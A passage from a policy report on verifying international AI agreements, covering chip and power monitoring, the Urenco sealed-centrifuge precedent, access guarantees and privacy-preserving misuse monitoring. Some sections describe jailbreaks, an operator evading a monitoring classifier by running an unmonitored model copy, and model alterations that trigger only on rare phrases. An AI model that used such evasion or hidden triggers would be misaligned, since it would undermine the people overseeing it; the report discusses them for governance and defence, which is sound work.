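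Measuring a whole building would need fewer sensors than measuring single chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three authors, looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's total electricity use. The paper tests this on simulated data, so the approach is at an earlier stage than the chip-level work.

Sensors can leak secrets too. Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers have reconstructed parts of a model's design from a GPU's physical emissions. If the inspecting state received detailed readings directly, it might learn how its rival's models work. It would be safer to analyse the readings in the shared data centre and release only the alarms.

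### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that existing proposals give too little attention to hidden chips. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity. They expect that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need.

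Chips already in use are hard to track. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is only a rough upper limit on how many chips one state could have hidden, but a secret project would need far fewer.

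Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites are harder to identify because cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and a hundred chips can fit in a shipping container.

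Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government disguised it, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. Their estimate relies on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. A secret site of that size would also need builders, electricians and engineers who might report it, which is a good reason to include whistleblowers in any agreement.

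### Purpose, benefits and copied weights

With enough access and working equipment, inspectors could learn where the declared chips are, roughly how much they compute, whether they are training a model or running one, and which model produced a particular answer. But many possible rules concern things that inspectors could not determine from these facts.

Purpose is hard to check, because a biologist developing a vaccine and one developing a weapon might ask a model the same question about how a virus enters a cell. The shared data centre could search for agreed warning signs, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, but this would not reveal what the person intended. It is equally hard to check who benefits, because once an answer has left the data centre, a company can pass it to an army without any sensor there detecting it.

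Harack and colleagues similarly expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of effort, partly because armies will not let rivals examine their weapons. A state that gives another state chips or technical knowledge must accept some risk of misuse.

Copied weights may be the most lasting problem. As with an exported model, nobody can confirm that a state has not kept another copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with very strong security and monitoring all activity there. That could work for a new model if monitoring began before training. For an existing model, inspectors would have to take the owner's word that nobody had already copied it.

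## Could these arrangements support an international AI agreement?

Since nobody can prove that a state has kept no secret copy of a model, an agreement has to rely on things that states can count, seal or withhold, such as chips and future updates. These measures are enough for some modest agreements. A home state could guarantee its partners about a year of service from a slightly older model, and rivals could limit very large training runs in the data centres they declare. A promise that a state's intelligence services will stay out of a foreign deployment is much harder to support, because successful spying often leaves no trace.

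As of late 2026, governments have discussed parts of such agreements but do not seem to have signed one with technical checks. The closest working precedent comes from nuclear energy, where a plant in the United States has enriched uranium since 2010 with European machines that its operator may use but not study.

### Sealed centrifuges in New Mexico

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. In fuel for most nuclear power stations, up to 5 per cent of the uranium atoms are the lighter kind, while bombs need about 90 per cent. The same machines can enrich uranium for either use, so governments guard their design closely.

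Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge work in the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and founded the company Urenco the next year. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain how the governments keep control. A committee of the three governments supervises Urenco and decides only by consensus, so any one of them can block a plant in a new country. Since a second treaty in 2005, a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), has owned the centrifuge designs. Urenco and a French nuclear company each own half of ETC. A committee of the three governments and France’s controls who may see ETC’s secrets, and the shareholders have no seat on it.

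A 1992 agreement with the United States allowed European centrifuges into the country. Urenco's American subsidiary runs the plant at Eunice, New Mexico, now the second largest of the four that Urenco lists. The centrifuges are "black boxes" even to the subsidiary, whose staff in principle have no access to the technology inside. Hibbs and Rengifo note a few "gray" areas. A small number of people at the subsidiary and at the American nuclear regulator have received some classified design information, partly so the regulator could judge the plant's safety.

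The agreement, published in Germany's law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994), allows only peaceful, non-explosive use of the technology, the plant, the uranium it enriches and any nuclear material later made with that uranium. Because American law can classify data that the plant generates, the agreement also gives Urenco and the European governments a right to see such data. The wording still left room for argument, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) found it difficult, without further documents, to judge whether the US Energy Department's legal position on the agreement was sound.

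Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how a centrifuge plant is used without learning how its machines work. They weigh the uranium that enters and leaves, and measure its enrichment. Rules that the centrifuge-owning states and the agency worked out in the early 1980s also let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year, at about two hours' notice, to look for pipework that would allow higher enrichment. The United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, accepts inspections voluntarily, and the agency can choose whether to inspect the Eunice plant.

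There is no public evidence that American officials have opened the centrifuges or misused the plant, although they have had some reason to. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can produce it. It has hired an American company, BWXT, to build a pilot plant for military needs instead of converting Eunice. A powerful host can evidently respect a sealed-equipment agreement for many years. But the United States has large stocks of old weapons material, so it has not yet had an urgent need to break the agreement.

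The European states were less successful at protecting the technology at home. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that later helped secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

In June 2026 Britain, one of Urenco's owners, asked the company to help make fuel for British nuclear submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials explains that the Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco to make such uranium for weapons but not for submarines, and that Britain could also build a separate military plant. The other governments could tell their representatives at ETC to vote against supplying the centrifuges, but the Dutch government told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The treaties therefore restrict Urenco's owners less than they restrict an outside host, and an AI agreement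 drafted by home states would probably favor those states in the same way.

### Why weights are harder to seal

A thief needs only suitable chips to run a stolen model's weights, whereas using stolen centrifuge drawings takes special metals, precision workshops and years of practice. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a two-terabyte model in less than three minutes.

Inspectors can also infer something about uranium's purpose from how enriched it is. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is not ordinary power-station fuel. If some is missing, the weights recorded going in and coming out won't match. An AI model, however, can answer a forbidden question without using up anything an inspector could weigh.

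Gloria Z, who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers AI agreements significantly harder to verify than nuclear ones for similar reasons. She suggests that chips may be the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Chips are also a better match for Urenco's centrifuges than weights are. A supplier could deliver sealed racks of chips that its own staff maintain, while the host provides electricity and receives answers. Inspectors could count the racks and check the seals. This would protect the weights inside only if any attempt by the host to open a rack would be noticed, and current server hardware gives little assurance of that.

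### Three designs for the ministries' service

In the three-state case, each kind of agreement would need to divide control differently. The designs below combine parts the report has already described.

| | Guaranteed access | No reading or steering | Limits between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A licensed company in the host state | A company that the client state and a neutral country run together | Each state's own companies |
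| Owner | The model company owns the weights; the client state owns the machines | The same | Each state's own companies |
| Key holders | The model company issues keys to the weights that last 12 months; the ministries hold the keys to their records | The ministries hold the keys to their records; signers in two countries vouch for the machines | The inspected state holds the keys to its records |
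| Approval of updates | The client state, after testing | The client state, after the fingerprint appears in a public log | Both states, for the monitoring devices only |
| Inspection | The home state counts chips and checks which model is running | A joint commission inspects the machines, outgoing traffic and every government demand for data | Each state counts the other's chips and re-runs samples in a shared building |
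| After a breach | The home state can stop new versions and chips; the client state can use its keys until they expire | The client state moves to a reserve model and publishes the evidence | Extra inspections within days, then the other state may suspend its own limits |

Update approval matters in all three cases because whoever controls updates can eventually change what everyone else has agreed to. The inspectors' own equipment needs the same protection as the model.

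### Guaranteed access for partners

The G7 discussed a version of guaranteed access four days after the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner. A limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would be exempt from the ban. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the aim was to help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

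Lutnick lifted the ban two weeks later, and no public agreement seems to have followed. By September the White House had a "trusted partner" programme that gave selected companies early access to the most advanced models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found its membership rules unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration had not published its wider framework for new models. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

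Britain's access to American models proved insecure that month without an agreement. The White House told American companies to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute their newest models, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that access returned in October after lobbying by a British minister.

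Researchers have proposed firmer terms. In February 2026, Chavez noted in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the White House had offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access. He suggested clearer rules on when the White House could suspend a service, and a practical right for customers to move their systems elsewhere. Stanford FSI's workshop memo discusses "assured access" in return for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, such a bargain would probably work best for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

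In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, South Korea, Japan, Britain, India, the UAE and others joined the United States in pledging to protect sensitive AI technology from theft by hostile states (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, a Korean summary of *Financial Times* reporting). A home state would want such a pledge, among other things, before it let weights go abroad. The summary mentions no guarantee of access in return.

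The design for guaranteed access uses the time-limited keys described earlier to delay a cut-off by most of a year. Legal orders for data would also yield less, because there is a local operator and the ministries hold their own keys. Testing gives the client state a chance to reject an altered model. The client state would notice a cut-off within hours, but it still has to trust the chip designers.

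The home state takes the larger risk, because it might not learn that weights had been stolen until a copy appeared elsewhere. It would probably offer only older models on these terms, while the G7 wanted the newest ones for cyber defence. However, the weights may not be safe at home either. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, telling *The Guardian* that AI companies' security could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This weakens the objection to exporting weights, but storing them in a second location still gives thieves another place to steal them from.

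### A promise not to read or steer

No government seems to have proposed a complete promise of this kind. The closest request came from companies responding to the Commerce Department's call for comments on its AI export programme. Chavez reports that several wanted the programme to address foreign customers' concerns about government access to data. He thinks the United States could offer clearer procedures, but that the strongest protection for very sensitive work is an operator under the client state's own control.

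The United States would have to exempt the deployment from the CLOUD Act and Section 702. Only Congress can do this securely, because a president can withdraw an executive order and American courts will apply a later statute even if it conflicts with a treaty. A more realistic version would allow some demands under these laws but send every demand through the joint commission, much as Europol vets American requests for Swift's banking data.

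To steer the deployment, an intelligence service would have to alter the model so that its answers favoured the home state, for example by understating the weaknesses in an American trade offer. The new version would appear in the public log at once. The ministries could then ask the old and new versions a fixed set of several hundred questions and compare the answers. This would probably reveal a broad slant, but not a change that affects answers only when a request contains a rare phrase.

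The design blocks legal orders and makes the model harder to alter, but the home state can still stop the service, and its agencies can still break in. The client state therefore has to trust the agencies the promise is meant to restrain. A breach could stay hidden for years. The public learned of the NSA's reported access to Swift's network only because Snowden leaked documents.

Even an unverifiable promise has some value, because it would give a company a legal reason to refuse an order and an employee a reason to report one. That might be enough for a ministry handling tax forms, but a trade negotiator should not rely on it.

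### Limits between rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty that would limit training to 10^24 calculations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4 in 2022, so the treaty would forbid most frontier training.

Governments have not come close to agreeing to this. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, who described no way of checking this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to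 coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The November commitment would be a poor place to start inspections. A human who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording, and an inspector in a data centre could not tell how carefully that person had considered each one. A limit on large training runs is easier to check because these runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months.

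Gloria Z gives an example of how even a small violation could matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 calculations a second, and the operator diverts 1 per cent of this capacity to secret training. The secret training gets 10^17 calculations a second and reaches a total of 10^24 in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The operator could run it in a second protected area on the same machines while the first area passes every check.

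If the network recorders captured this work, inspectors who re-ran 300 random pieces of recorded work each month would have about one chance in 8,000 of missing it three months in a row. But secret work that stays inside the building may never cross the recorded connection. Inspectors would then depend on electricity and chip measurements, which cannot yet rule out a diversion of this size.

This agreement lets each rival check the other while keeping most of its own secrets. Both have to trust the monitoring equipment, the guards at the shared building and their own intelligence about undeclared chips. A large violation at a declared site might be detected within weeks, but one at a hidden site could take years to detect. The agreement does not prevent a deployment's own government from reading, altering or stopping it.

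### Watching for misuse without reading requests

Developers want to know when customers use a model to plan an attack, but a private deployment is designed to keep developers from seeing the requests. Keeping Fable 5 records for 30 days also helped Anthropic deal with jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The company suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so it tried to make them either narrow or very expensive to find, and relied on monitoring to stop successful ones quickly. Without the records, its staff would have been less able to study how a jailbreak worked.

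Gloria Z argues that monitoring and privacy can coexist if software does the monitoring inside protected hardware. A classifier checks every request before the model answers. If the classifier flags a request as suspicious, a second protected system examines the conversation and determines what action to take. An auditor reads the monitoring code in advance and uses remote attestation to confirm that every machine is running it, without seeing anyone's requests.

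Such a system could also search the ministries' stored records, encrypted with the ministries' own keys under an arrangement like those Anthropic and OpenAI have offered. If officials sent 100,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. The second system could dismiss most of these, and cleared staff in the client state could read the rest. The model company would learn little about a confirmed case beyond its type, as in OpenAI's scheme.

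Review by the client government's own staff would work reasonably well against a rogue official or a hacker with a stolen password, but not if the government itself were misusing the model. The home state would therefore want an automatic alert that the client could not suppress, and the client would worry about what else might trigger it.

That worry is justified, because a classifier trained to recognise bomb designs could also be trained to recognise a negotiating position. The model company would be reluctant to publish the classifier, because attackers could practise against a copy. The client state could test it on harmless documents and limit alerts to a fixed list of categories. It should also approve every new version and be able to restore the previous one, because a classifier that blocked every request would in effect cut off its access to the model.

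The technical weaknesses are mostly those of confidential computing in general. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which stressed that settings left out of the hardware's fingerprint could undermine the protection. The operator could also start a second, unmonitored copy of the model. For a closed model, the company can prevent this by releasing the keys only to software that includes the monitor. This does not work for an open-weight model or a rival's own model, because the state already has usable weights.

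Automated monitoring is therefore a practical compromise between a developer and a friendly government. Between rivals, it adds little to the checks they would need anyway, because each would suspect the other of attacking the hardware.

### When evidence becomes access

The dispute over the UK AI Security Institute shows that giving one state evidence about an AI model can require a concession from another. Britain needs to use unreleased models to learn how dangerous they are. But that access also gives a foreign government an early look at capabilities its own companies and agencies may want. The United States had reason to worry about this even with a close ally, and it would worry far more about Chinese testers.

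Evidence that helps inspectors could also help a rival, even when it is not obviously sensitive. A chip's performance counters, which record how hard its parts are working, could help inspectors find undeclared work, but researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from protected areas of chips. A complete list of a rival's data centres would help inspectors count chips, but after the Iranian strikes in the Gulf, any government would recognise that the list could also be used to choose targets.

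The 1992 centrifuge agreement partly addressed this problem by specifying in advance who could see which data. An AI agreement could do the same and limit the use of that data to verification, as the EU limited the use of Swift's data to counter-terrorism. Rivals would also need the shared data centre, since neither can check what the other's analysts do with a file once they have it.

If inspectors may ask unlimited questions, even the "pass" or "fail" results that leave the shared building can reveal secret information. An inspector could estimate the size of a secret model by asking whether it had more than one trillion weights, then more than two trillion, and so on. The agreement should therefore specify the tests in advance and limit how often either side can repeat them.

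### Is it enough to detect a breach?

Supporters of imperfect walls can point out that nuclear inspections work without physically preventing anyone from building a bomb. The IAEA tries to detect missing material soon enough for other states to respond. It aims to detect the loss within roughly one month for material that could go straight into a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing.

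By the same reasoning, detection helps to stop a violation of an AI agreement if finding it and responding to it take less time than the violator needs to benefit from it. Monthly checks could catch a secret training run that takes 116 days, provided that the evidence covers the run and the other state acts quickly. They could not prevent the theft of weights that can be copied in three minutes, or protect a negotiating position that an intelligence service has already read.

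In those cases, detection can only deter cheating. A state has no reason to cheat if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability of being caught and penalized, *L* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain it expects from cheating. If it expects to be caught half the time, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. For secret reading, *p* may be very small, so even a severe penalty might not deter it.

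The penalty must also be one the other side would actually impose. A client state that rents its chips, cloud and models from the home state would hurt itself badly by breaking off relations. It might threaten to withhold minerals or cancel large contracts, but Stanford FSI's memo warns that such leverage may work only once, because the home state will then look for alternatives. Rivals with their own AI industries are in a better position, since each can respond to a violation by resuming the training it had agreed to limit.

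### Would any wall survive a crisis?

The pessimistic case is that a powerful home state will ignore its promises when it feels seriously threatened. Events in 2026 partly support this. The United States cut off every foreign user of two models over a disputed flaw, then blocked British safety testers three months later. Neither happened in a war. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly" withdraw the best American models from foreigners (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). No foreign court can make an American president restore access.

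Breaking a promise makes other countries trust a government less, and this may have influenced Washington. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the June order made some foreign governments doubt that they could depend on the United States. The government lifted the order after 18 days and restored the British testers' access within weeks. That is encouraging for ordinary disputes, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis in which leaders believe that foreign access to a model could lead to many deaths.

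The pessimists' case is strongest for protections that need the home state's continued cooperation, and weaker for things it has already handed over. An American order could stop Anthropic from answering requests in June, but it could not have erased a working model from a disconnected data centre in Europe. Moving Swift's European messages out of the United States similarly limited what an American order could reach.

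An access agreement could allow for this with an emergency clause. The home state could withhold new versions immediately but would have to leave existing keys valid until they expired, unless both governments agreed that the model itself was dangerous. The home state's leaders would then have a lawful response short of a complete cut-off, and the ministries would know how many months they had to replace the service.
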